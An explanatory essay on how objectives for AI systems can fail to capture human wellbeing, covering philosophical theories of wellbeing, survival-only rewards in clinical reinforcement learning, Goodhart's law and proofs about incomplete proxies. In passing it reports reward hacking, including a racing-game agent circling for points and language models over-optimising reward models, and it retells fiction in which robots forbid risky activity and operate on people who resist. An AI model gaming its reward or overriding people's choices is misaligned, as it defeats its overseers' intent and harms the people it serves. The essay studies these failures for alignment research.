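# Specifying AI objectives that capture human wellbeing, not only survival or stated preferences

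## What is an objective, and what is wellbeing?

In artificial intelligence (AI), an objective is the standard that designers use to score a system's behaviour and that they train or instruct the system to meet. Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it. Objectives matter for wellbeing whenever AI systems affect how people live, as when a feed picks the next video or a chatbot advises on a diagnosis. The easiest objectives to set are based on things people can count, such as deaths, clicks or star ratings, but people care about much more than those. Researchers call the task of getting AI systems to act on what people intend or value "alignment", and choosing the objective is a large part of it.

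Designers cannot leave the objective out. Researchers commonly define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) says that, under this definition, an artificial agent will necessarily pursue some goal.

### How a system comes to have an objective

The engineers of a car's route planner want it to give the driver a good trip. No sensor measures that, so they write a rule that scores each route by how many minutes it takes, with fewer being better. This rule is the planner's objective function. Minutes are a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of what they really want. The true objective is a good trip, meaning what the driver actually values. That may include a safe road and a child who isn't carsick, but nobody has written it down. The planner's policy maps each situation (this junction, this traffic) to an action (turn left),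 and optimisation is the search for the policy that scores best. If the quickest road home saves one minute by crossing a hill with thirty hairpin bends, the planner chooses it. That choice is correct under its objective function, even if the bends make the child carsick.

The minutes rule is a score that somebody wrote by hand. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the score is a reward, a number that the system receives after each step. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the total reward, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …. Engineers call the rule that assigns these numbers a reward function, which is an objective function under another name. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the computer racing game CoastRunners. The agent went in circles, collecting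 points, and never finished the race. Gabriel warns that even a proxy that is almost right can have an optimum that is disastrous by the standard of the true objective.

Developers can also learn the score from people's judgements. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure for language models. A model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person (or, increasingly, another model) picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to build a reward function, then update the language model's parameters so that its output scores highly. When people make the choices, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A route planner could work similarly. Drivers would give their trips star ratings, a second model would learn to predict those ratings, and the planner would choose the route with the highest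 predicted rating. Ratings are probably a better measure of a good trip than travel time is, but they are still a proxy, because drivers can rate only what they noticed.

An objective can also be stated in words. A driver might ask for a pleasant route home, or a developer might write pages of principles and train a model to follow them. Words can express things that a score leaves out, but the system has to interpret them, and a literal reading can harm the person who asked, as it did King Midas when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.

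Alignment researchers mostly use preferences in place of values. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described the "values" in question, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used utility maximisation, which frames the problem as making a single number as large as possible. The sample favours this result because the team drew it from papers that cite four well-known works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. The annotators also agreed just 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22. It is therefore safer to say "most papers" than "79%". Still, researchers who substitute preferences for values take a side, perhaps without noticing, in an old dispute about what makes a life go well.

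### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is good for a person in itself. This excludes wealth, which the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives as an example of an instrumental good, one that is valuable only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* allows that health may be one constituent of wellbeing but describes it as implausible that health is the only one. Wellbeing also differs from moral goodness. Giving to charity may be morally good, but it may or may not be good for the giver.

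*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) sorted theories of wellbeing into three families that philosophers still use: hedonism, desire theories and objective lists.

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, measured each pleasure by its duration and intensity. The best argument for the view is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit people except by giving them enjoyment.

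The experience machine is the standard objection to the view that only feelings matter for wellbeing. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while the person floated in a tank and believed it was all happening. If feelings were all that mattered, everyone should plug in. Nozick thought most of us would refuse, because we want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not build. In 1989 he added that few parents would wish on their child a life of great satisfaction in which friends snicker behind the child's back and a seemingly loving spouse is having secret affairs.

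For decades textbooks treated this as a refutation of hedonism. Experiments collected in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* have since made that less certain. In one study 84% of participants refused to plug in; in another, with a shorter text, 71% did. But when the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already inside the machine, only 13% chose reality in one version of the question. In another experiment, about a stranger who had already spent half her life plugged in, 55% chose pleasure for her. The participants in both of these experiments were students, and De Brigard's samples were small. *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) argues that risk aversion and status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are, may explain the refusals. The results weaken the inference from "most people refuse" to "reality matters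 in itself". They do less to weaken the case of the deceived child, where the question is which of two lives that feel identical is better. In a survey of that kind more than 90% preferred the real life, though participants could not answer that the two were equally good.

On a desire theory, people's wellbeing consists in getting what they want. What they want has to actually happen, but they need not feel satisfied, so the would-be novelist in the tank is badly off. The theory's main attraction, according to Heathwood (2014) in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, is that it is hard to believe we benefit a woman by giving her things that will never interest her. The philosopher Peter Railton called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good", a line that Fanciullo takes as a starting point in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*. Economists also had a practical reason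 to like the theory, because they could observe people's choices but not their thoughts and feelings.

Desires can be ill-informed. Heathwood describes someone who craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual fix is to count only what people would want if they knew and vividly appreciated the facts. James Griffin illustrated a problem with this fix using caviar. He might love it if he were better educated, but giving it to him when he has not acquired the taste does not benefit him. Heathwood would rather leave the theory unchanged. He argues that eating the pie is good in itself for the person who craves it, but bad overall because the illness frustrates so many of their other desires.

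Desires can also have nothing to do with one's own life. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and years later the stranger recovers without Parfit learning of it. The simplest desire theory implies that the recovery improves Parfit's life, which seems absurd. One can restrict the theory to desires about one's own life, but the resulting distinction is odd. Under the restricted theory, an exile who wanted to be a successful parent is worse off if their child fails because of a bad upbringing, but not if the child dies in an avalanche without the exile knowing.

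Another of Parfit's cases is relevant to any technology that can create the desires it then satisfies. Someone injects you with an addictive drug. Each morning you wake with a very strong desire for another dose, which is always available and is neither pleasant nor painful to take. If wellbeing is the sum of fulfilled desires, the injection has made your life better. Parfit thought this was plainly wrong and proposed counting only "global" preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a long stretch of it. Almost everyone would prefer a life without the addiction, even if the desire for the drug were always fulfilled.

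According to objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty among the good things, and deception and the loss of liberty among the bad. The best argument for a list uses John Rawls's example of a gifted person who knows all the options and wants above everything to count blades of grass. If you think this person's life goes worse than it might have, the desire theory fails even when it counts only fully informed desires. List theorists also claim that people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them, rather than deception being bad for them because they don't want it.

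Critics call objective-list theories elitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. One reply is to put autonomy on the list. Another, which Parfit suggested without endorsing, is that knowledge or love benefits only people who also want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so one can hold a highly elitist view of the good life and still strictly oppose interfering in anyone's. That answer works better for a philosopher, who only has to describe a good life, than for an engineer, whose system acts on whatever is in its objective. If the objective includes the list but not the ban on interference, the system will interfere in people's lives.

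### One patient and three different acts

*Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports "flourishing" (a broad, many-sided idea of wellbeing), does not choose among theories of wellbeing. It argues that virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness, so an AI system should support the whole cycle. This approach may be good enough much of the time, but it gives no guidance when these goods conflict, as they often do in a hospital.

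Suppose an AI system advises on the care of a seventy-year-old woman with incurable cancer. With intensive treatment she would live about eighteen months, most of them in hospital and many with nausea. With care at home she would live about ten months, in serious pain unless she took morphine. She says she wants to go home without morphine because she believes it would leave her too confused to talk to her grandchildren, but the dose she needs wouldn't do that.

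An objective that counts only months of life would keep the patient on the ward. One that satisfies her stated preference would send her home in pain. The best act for her wellbeing is to send her home with morphine. The theories of wellbeing agree in this case because she would suffer less, would want the drug if she knew the facts, and would keep the conversations that most lists of goods include.

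The theories no longer agree if the morphine really would cloud the woman's mind and she knows this but still refuses it. A hedonist who looks only at how pleasant her hours are would recommend the drug anyway. A desire theorist would withhold it, and a list theorist would have to weigh clear thought against pain. Parfit relates that Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria.

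Health economists weight each month of life by its quality, which helps with the comparison but does not settle it. Parfit compared fifty years of extremely high quality with an indefinitely long life barely worth living. If we add up the good in each day, the long life eventually has the higher total, which was one of his reasons for rejecting this kind of addition.

None of this entitles the system to give her morphine against her stated wishes. The obvious step is to tell her about the dose.

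### What an AI system could align with

Gabriel's essay distinguishes six things that people may mean when they ask for aligned AI. The definitions below are his, and the patient from the first version of the case shows how they differ.

| Target | What the agent does | For the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Sends her home, no morphine |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Looks for pain relief that keeps her mind clear |
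| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Notes the painkillers she has left in the packet, and offers none |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Plans for morphine |
| Interest or wellbeing | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Plans for morphine, whatever she would want |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Explains the dose and accepts her answer |

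Gabriel justifies each target by the faults of the one before it. An AI that follows people's intentions avoids taking instructions too literally, but people can intend foolish or harmful things. Behaviour supplies plenty of data, yet many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. The untouched painkillers could reflect a fear of confusion, a dislike of swallowing pills or a bad memory. People also choose things that harm them, hold preferences about how others should live, and learn to want less when they have had little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses the same list and reports that developers still rely heavily on what users choose or click, despite an emerging consensus that this is not enough. Using the preferences people would have if fully informed removes some of these errors, but, as Hume held, a perfectly informed person can still want to do harm.

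Wellbeing has two advantages in this comparison. Gabriel thinks that people disagree less about the core of a good life (health, security, education, relationships) than about what reason requires, and a system that served those interests would not help its user towards self-harm. But he considers wellbeing incomplete as an objective. Stealing may be in my interest even though I have no right to steal, and an interest-based objective has to settle whose interests count and how to weigh one person's interests against another's. He therefore turns to values, by which he means moral principles that can combine a person's own direction with limits on what the system may do.

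*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely for anyone to build with. It proposes treating values as the criteria people use in choosing, except the merely instrumental ones, so that researchers can ask people about real choices and which criteria guided them. The objection seems fair. Values cover the most of what people care about, but they are the hardest for an engineer to compute. Wellbeing leaves out justice between people, but it is easier to assess, because a nurse can ask the woman whether she is in pain and whether her grandchildren have visited.

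## What goes wrong when the goal is only to keep people alive?

Hospitals always record the date of a patient's death, but rarely whether the patient's grandchildren have visited. Two people who read the same chart will agree on whether the patient lived, and nearly everyone wants to avoid death. For these reasons, researchers who study seriously ill patients commonly use mortality as a main outcome, as Rubin, Buehler and Halpern (2016) observed in *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses*. Engineers who train AI systems on hospital records have often done the same.

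A survival-only objective measures only whether people live or die, or how long they live. Such an objective can be easy to explain to a doctor. In *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, Nanayakkara (2022) proposed training a system to maximise a patient's chance of leaving intensive care alive. If h₁ is the risk of dying in the first hour, h₂ the risk in the second and so on, that chance is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)… up to the last hour of the stay. The system scores each treatment by its estimate of this chance, which doctors can compare with their own. But Nanayakkara conceded that "not all survivors are the same", since many people who survive sepsis later return to hospital or die early.

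An objective that only counts survivors scores a patient who walks home the same as one who will never again breathe without a machine. The date on which designers count survivors also matters. If a woman with incurable cancer would be alive after ninety days whether she stayed on the ward or went home, with or without morphine, then an objective based on 90-day survival, unlike one that counts months of life, gives no reason to prefer any of these plans.

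### Robots that guard people from harm

Science fiction writers reached this problem long before engineers did. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires robots to obey people unless this conflicts with the First. A robot that took the First Law literally would therefore have to pull the cigarette from a smoker's mouth, even if the smoker told it not to.

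Jack Williamson explored the consequences in his story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947). Small black robots called humanoids, whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", arrive in a town. Troynovant's essay *Perfect Servants* treats this motto as a shorter version of Asimov's laws. The humanoids work for free, take over every job and forbid anything that might hurt someone, which according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* covers whatever is "dangerous, exciting, or new". They operate on the brains of people who resist, and those people then say they are happy. By the end, the main character, a salesman, sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do. Williamson later traced the story's feeling to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother was so afraid of the surroundings that she kept him in a crib for too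 long.

The story is not evidence about real machines, and its humanoids want people to be content as well as safe, so the brain surgery is closer to Nozick's experience machine than to a survival-only objective. But the bans follow from the motto alone, because almost everything worth doing carries some risk, and a rule that always puts safety first would forbid almost all of it.

### Training a system on who lives

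Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to learn the best doses from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. They described each patient by 48 variables every four hours and sorted these descriptions into 750 types of condition. For each type, the system could choose among 25 combinations of doses. The only reward it received came at the end of a record, and was +100 if the patient was alive after ninety days and −100 if the patient had died.

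Ignoring a small discount for later rewards, a treatment with survival probability p has an expected reward of 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. A treatment that gives a 62% chance of survival but leaves most survivors on a ventilator would score 24. One that gives a 60% chance, with most survivors walking home, would score 20, so the system would recommend the first.

Nobody has shown that the sepsis system made choices like that. On records from 128 other hospitals, Komorowski and colleagues estimated a median value of 84.5 for the system's policy and 56.9 for the doctors', and mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the system's suggestions. They did not report how the survivors fared. They also excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival and their decisions would have distorted the system's training.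 This exclusion makes sense for training, but it removes many of the cases in which survival had stopped being the aim.

Death is also a poor signal to learn from. Peng, Ding and colleagues pointed out in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that it comes after a long series of decisions, and it is hard to tell which of them was responsible. They trained a second model to predict a patient's risk of death from the latest measurements, and rewarded each treatment that lowered the predicted risk. This gives the system feedback sooner, but its objective is still only survival.

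Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, went further and took mortality out of the reward. They argued that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care, so a system that learns only from deaths can credit or blame treatments for outcomes they didn't cause. Their medR method uses a language model to write a reward function for each disease. The reward rises when the patient's vital signs and test results improve, with less weight given to older measurements. It falls as treatment becomes more intense, because heavy doses can improve a patient's measurements for a while but do damage later.

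Xu and colleagues compared medR with a survival-only reward of ±100 in three tasks. They measured how often each system's choices matched those of doctors whose patients survived. In sepsis, the survival-only system matched them 25.4% of the time and medR 27.7%. The figures were 19.8% and 24.2% for ventilator settings, and 50.8% and 66.4% for dialysis doses, but in these two tasks the results varied so much between runs that the ranges overlap. They also used the records to estimate how well each policy would have scored if it had chosen the treatments. The survival-only policy did much worse than medR in sepsis and ventilation and about the same in dialysis. But a language model wrote the reward function used for this scoring, and there is no particular reason to expect a policy trained to prevent deaths to score well on it.

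Xu and colleagues warn that "simply maximizing survival may move the patient away from wellbeing". This is a reasonable argument, but they did not test it, because they did not measure whether patients were in pain, could look after themselves or were glad to be alive. Their experiments do support the narrower claim that mortality is a noisy training signal. Even medR still relies on mortality as a check, since they chose among candidate reward functions partly by how closely each tracked survival.

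They also had to decide which deaths to count. For their survival-only comparison, they counted deaths in intensive care and ignored later ones, reasoning that a system penalised for a death sixty days after discharge might learn that discharging patients is a mistake. "Survival" is less clear-cut than it looks, because one team might measure it when patients leave the unit and another after ninety days.

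### What happens when survival is left out

If survival alone is a poor objective, designers might be tempted to reward comfort instead. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, examined what happens when they do. They used the records of 47,144 intensive-care stays by 30,087 adults to train systems that suggest hourly doses of four kinds of drug: opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. Apart from discounting, the total reward for a stay was

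reward = −(w₁ × average reported pain) − (w₂ × death),

where average pain runs from 0 to 1, and death is 1 if the patient died in hospital or within thirty days of discharge and 0 otherwise.

One policy was trained on pain alone, with w₂ set to zero. The other was trained with w₂ at ten times w₁, which makes going from the worst possible pain throughout the stay to no pain worth as much as a ten-percentage-point fall in the risk of death. Training also penalised both policies for doses far from what doctors had given, so both mostly resembled ordinary practice.

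Romero-Hernández and Camara did not use either policy to treat patients. They set aside a fifth of the stays for testing and scored each stay by how closely the doctors' doses matched each policy's suggestions. They then measured the association between this agreement and death with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. For the pain-only policy the correlation was 0.119, so patients whose doses were closer to its suggestions died somewhat more often. For the joint policy it was −0.316, so they died less often. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less reported pain.

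The two policies differed most on patients with many other illnesses. For these patients, the pain-only policy suggested more opioids and less propofol, and the joint policy did the reverse. Neither policy had access to diagnoses, so both must have relied on signs of frailty in the course of the stay. For one patient with especially many conditions, the joint policy tended to suggest lower opioid doses than the doctors or the pain-only policy, which fits clinical guidelines for frail patients.

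These correlations cannot show that following one policy would kill people or that following the other would save them. Doctors often give dying patients large doses of opioids to keep them comfortable. A policy that recommends large doses for such patients will match their doctors' doses, so matching will correlate with death even if the drugs shorten nobody's life. The joint policy's better-looking result has the same problem. Its doses differed more from doctors' doses for patients with more illnesses, who die more often anyway, so matching would correlate with survival whether or not the policy's doses were any good. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge this kind of confounding and call their findings preliminary. The correlation between the sepsis system's suggested doses and low mortality has the same weakness.

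The causal reading is even harder to accept because agreement with the joint policy was associated with a larger reduction in pain than agreement with the policy trained on pain alone. That would be surprising if the correlations measured the policies' effects, but less surprising if they partly reflected how sick the patients were.

The case against leaving out survival holds whatever these numbers are, because when w₂ is zero, a course of drugs that ended all pain and killed the patient a week after discharge would get a perfect score. The correlations suggest that a learner trained on real records may drift toward relieving pain at the expense of survival. They don't show how a policy trained only on mortality would have treated pain, because Romero-Hernández and Camara did not train one.

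### States that patients rate as bad as death

A survival-only objective assumes that any life is better than none. In 2015 and 2016, Rubin, Buehler and Halpern asked 180 seriously ill patients in a Philadelphia hospital to rate a series of conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 68.9% rated bowel and bladder incontinence as equal to or worse than death, 67.2% said the same of needing a breathing tube to live, and 53.9% of needing care around the clock. But more than 70% rated life in a wheelchair as somewhat or much better than death, so the patients were not rejecting disability in general.

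These answers do not show that two-thirds of the patients would rather die than be incontinent. One of the researchers explained why in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for CHIBE, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. People asked about a single problem tend to give it too much weight, and some may have pictured a much wider decline. Most of the patients were not in the conditions they were rating, and people often adapt to things they once thought they could not bear.

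In *Measuring patients' medical treatment preferences in advance care planning* (2024), 76.6% of patients preferred care that was more likely to shorten their lives but would cause no major health problems, while 23.4% wanted to live as long as possible despite a higher risk of such problems. More than 60% thought life would be barely livable or not livable at all in each of the impaired conditions described to them, but only 2.5% said this of their own current health. This gap may exist because they were in fairly good health, or because a condition seems worse to people who don't have it.

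People who have been through intensive care know more about what they are judging. In *Health concerns of intensive care survivors and research participation willingness*, Kaniyamparambil, Goldsmith and colleagues (2024) asked 286 patients who were about to leave Australian intensive care units to rate eight worries from 0 to 10. The median rating was 8 for severe disability with a need for ongoing care, and also for never being able to go home. Dying had the lowest median, 5. But death may have worried these patients less because they had just survived and it had become less likely. Their ratings of dying also varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 1 to 10.

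*What outcomes should be evaluated in critically ill patients?* reports that patients who had recovered from acute lung failure ranked survival as the second least important outcome, while doctors and researchers ranked it at the top. It also points out that surveys of survivors are biased because they leave out everyone who died. In a COVID-19 survey, *International Survey to Establish Prioritized Outcomes for Trials*, however, patients and their families gave death the highest importance score, 7.5, followed by respiratory failure at 6.6. Members of the public and health professionals scored the two almost equally.

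The surveys make it hard to defend an objective that counts every life as better than death, although they do not establish how many people are living lives they would consider worse than death.

### Is survival a precondition of everything else?

Any sensible objective for a hospital has to include survival, because people need to be alive to have whatever else they value. Dead patients cannot talk to their grandchildren, finish a book or change their minds about treatment. This is also why an objective that only reduces pain is dangerous. But survival is not enough, because people can be kept alive without the other things they value.

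Ranking survival first and using other goods only to break ties would still leave those goods with little influence, because exact ties almost never happen. A visit from the grandchildren brings a small risk of infection, and a walk in the garden brings a small risk of a fall. Under the humanoids' rule, any difference in survival outweighs everything else, so these risks would be enough to rule out both the visit and the walk.

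Few people seem to rank their own survival above everything else. Donaldson, Keywood and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 former intensive-care patients in depth for *Intensive care decision‐making, survival and dying well*. Of the 25 who filled in a questionnaire about their memories, 19 recalled hallucinations. One participant had begged a nurse to turn the machine off. Participants were asked what chance of survival would make them willing to go through it again. The median answer was 30%, with a range from 1% to 90%, and one person would not accept it at any chance. If survival outranked everything else for them, any chance above zero would have been enough. Yet a median of 30% means that many would go through it again even if they would probably die, so survival mattered a great deal to them. The sample was small and included only people who had survived.

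A larger survey, *When is it considered reasonable to start a risky and uncomfortable treatment* (2021), found the same disagreement. It asked people what chance of survival they would need before accepting such a treatment themselves. About 29% gave a figure in the lowest third of the scale, 37% in the middle third and 34% in the highest.

The precondition argument is most convincing when nobody knows what the patient wants. Death cannot be undone, while a patient kept alive may recover, adapt or refuse further treatment later. *Health-related Quality of Life among hospitalized older people awaiting residential aged care* followed 230 people who survived for four months after a hospital stay. At the start, 30% of them were in a state rated worse than death, and by the end 20% were. This is a reason to keep an unconscious accident victim alive while doctors look for relatives. It is a much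 weaker reason in the case of the woman with cancer, who can say what she wants and whose illness will not improve.

If survival no longer outranks everything else, someone has to decide how much it counts, and that decision can be built into a scoring rule without being obvious. Some intensive care trials count the days a patient spends alive and out of hospital. *Reporting of Hospital-Free Days As an Outcome Measure in Critical Care Trials* (2025) found that most of them give zero to patients who die during the follow-up period. A patient who dies on the second day then scores the same as one who survives but spends the whole period in hospital. Several trials score a death as −1 instead, so the difference between dying and surviving in hospital for the whole period equals the value of one day out of hospital.

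The figure the public gives also varies by country and by the circumstances people are asked to imagine. In *Does context matter?* (2025), people in three countries compared descriptions of ill health with being dead. In the results, 15.5% of the health states ranked as worse than death in Australia, 12.2% in the United Kingdom and 5.3% in Ireland. When people were asked to imagine having three months to live and limited support, the shares rose to 32.5%, 24.6% and 14.7%.

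## Why can pursuing an incomplete objective harder make things worse?

Pursuing an incomplete objective can do a lot of good at first, but it tends to cause trouble once the system has used up the easy improvements and can raise its score only by worsening something the score leaves out. Early on, a hospital that starts counting deaths will probably prevent some of them, and a route planner that considers only travel time usually finds a decent route. The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in British monetary policy, and researchers now use the term "Goodhart's law" for the general pattern that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

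This pattern occurs in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, as summarised in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), optimised against an imperfect reward model and judged the results with a stronger one that stood in for real preferences. The imperfect model's score can keep rising after the stronger model's score has levelled off or begun to fall. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a high reward goes with better answers early in training, but this no longer holds once training pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data.

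Several mathematical results give conditions under which pursuing an incomplete objective harder has to make things worse. The conclusions are alarming, but they depend heavily on the assumptions.

### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. In its example, the designer of a system that recommends videos or posts cares about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community wellbeing (D). Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to increase only A and B.

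Under the model's main assumptions, the person's utility, U, rises whenever any attribute rises and the others stay the same. The proxy rises with every attribute it includes and does not depend on the rest. Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses more of them. No attribute k can fall below its floor, bₖ. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go.

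Theorem 1 states that if the world settles at some state s*, every attribute that the objective leaves out is at its floor (s*ₖ = bₖ). To see why, suppose diversity were still above its floor at s*. Lowering it by a small amount ε would free resources that the robot could use to raise revenue by a small amount δ. The new state is possible, and its proxy score is higher because the proxy counts revenue and ignores diversity. This contradicts the assumption that the robot reaches the highest possible proxy score. The same argument works for community wellbeing, or for anything else the objective omits.

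Whether this is bad depends on where the floors are and what the person gets in return. Suppose utility is A + B + C + D, the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, and no attribute can fall below 0. Because of the squares, each extra point of an attribute uses up more of the 100 than the last. The feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue and a happy community. The system then raises A and B together, and C and D shrink together to stay within the limit.

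| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete objective is an excellent guide up to (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility reaches its maximum of 20. After that, the system keeps raising its proxy score while utility falls. The trade-off is worst in the last step, where the proxy rises by 0.14 and utility falls by 1.86.

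Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point using sensitivity, the utility a person gains per unit of resources spent on an attribute. In this example, an attribute at level x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x). At the start, sensitivity is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity, so moving resources from diversity to revenue raises the person's utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 1/10. Moving more resources after that lowers the person's utility, but the system continues because its objective gives no weight to C or D.

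A fall from 16 to 14.1 is a modest loss, but Theorem 2 gives the conditions for an unlimited one. For any level of utility u, however low, the set of states that the resources allow and that have a utility of at least u must be compact. Here, this roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this condition holds for every u if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility down to u or lower, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

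How far utility can fall depends heavily on the floor, the lowest value an omitted attribute can take. In a simpler case, the objective counts attribute A but omits attribute C. Suppose utility is A + C, A is at least 0, and the resource limit is A²/10 + C ≤ 50. Utility peaks at 52.5 when A is 5. As the robot keeps raising A, utility falls to 30 when A is 20, −10 when A is 30, and −850 when A is 100. The fall stops only if C has a floor. If C cannot go below 0, the robot has to stop when A is about 22.4, where utility is also 22.4. Utility can end up negative only if the floor is below about −28.

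In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's four-attribute feed, the squares sum to at most 100, so no attribute can be lower than −10 even without a separate floor. The loss is therefore limited, although they present the example as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2. Losses in most things people value are probably limited too. The hospital surveys suggest that a patient's quality of life can fall below the level of death, but it can't fall forever. The theorem's practical lesson is that the damage from leaving something out of an objective depends on how bad it can get, and pain and loneliness can be severe.

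An objective can include every attribute people care about and still cause this problem if it trades them off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied such objectives in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, responding to Neth's criticism that the original model considers too few kinds of proxy, since an objective might include everything people care about in a simplified form. The objectives they studied at least lead to a state where nothing can improve without something else getting worse, but some of those states may be terrible. A restaurant's system might count both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and still end up serving as many cheap, unpleasant meals as the budget allows.

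The outcome depends on how wrong the weights are. Suppose the feed's objective counts all four attributes but gives A and B twice the weight of C and D. The feed then settles at a utility of about 19.0, close to the best possible and well above the starting point of 16. With ten times the weight, it settles at about 15.5, which is worse than if the designer had left the feed alone.

Cross and colleagues also considered tests of how often a system's values agree with people's. In one example, a system controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. It assigns the same values as people to three of the settings and gives its highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. The system would pass a test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings, and would then crash the trains. The example proves only that such objectives exist. Cross and colleagues don't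 address how likely training is to produce one, and they describe a similar construction in one of their proofs as "not particularly natural".

### Treating a means as an end

Objectives can also go wrong when designers include something extra. Suppose an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. The assistant has to separate what *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) calls terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental ones.

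Marklund and colleagues built a very small world in which confusing the means with the goal is disastrous, even though an agent that values the means starts out in the right direction. The agent begins in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches the means, where the reward is −1. One more move takes it to the goal, where the reward is M, and after that it returns to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common state or at the means.

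Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. In each round, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the goal. A round therefore averages 102 steps and earns −1 + 20 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest rate any policy can achieve.

Suppose the designer gives the means a reward of 1 instead of −1 to encourage progress. Under this proxy, always moving earns (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the means earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy will go to the means and never leave. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average in this world.

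The agent gets trapped only if the goal is rare enough. Marklund and colleagues illustrate their example with M = 20 and ε = 1/15. A round then takes 17 steps, and always moving earns 21/17, or about 1.24 per step, under the proxy. Because this is more than 1, the agent would keep going and the designer's small error would do no harm. With M at 20, a reward of 1 for the means traps the agent only when ε is below 1/19.

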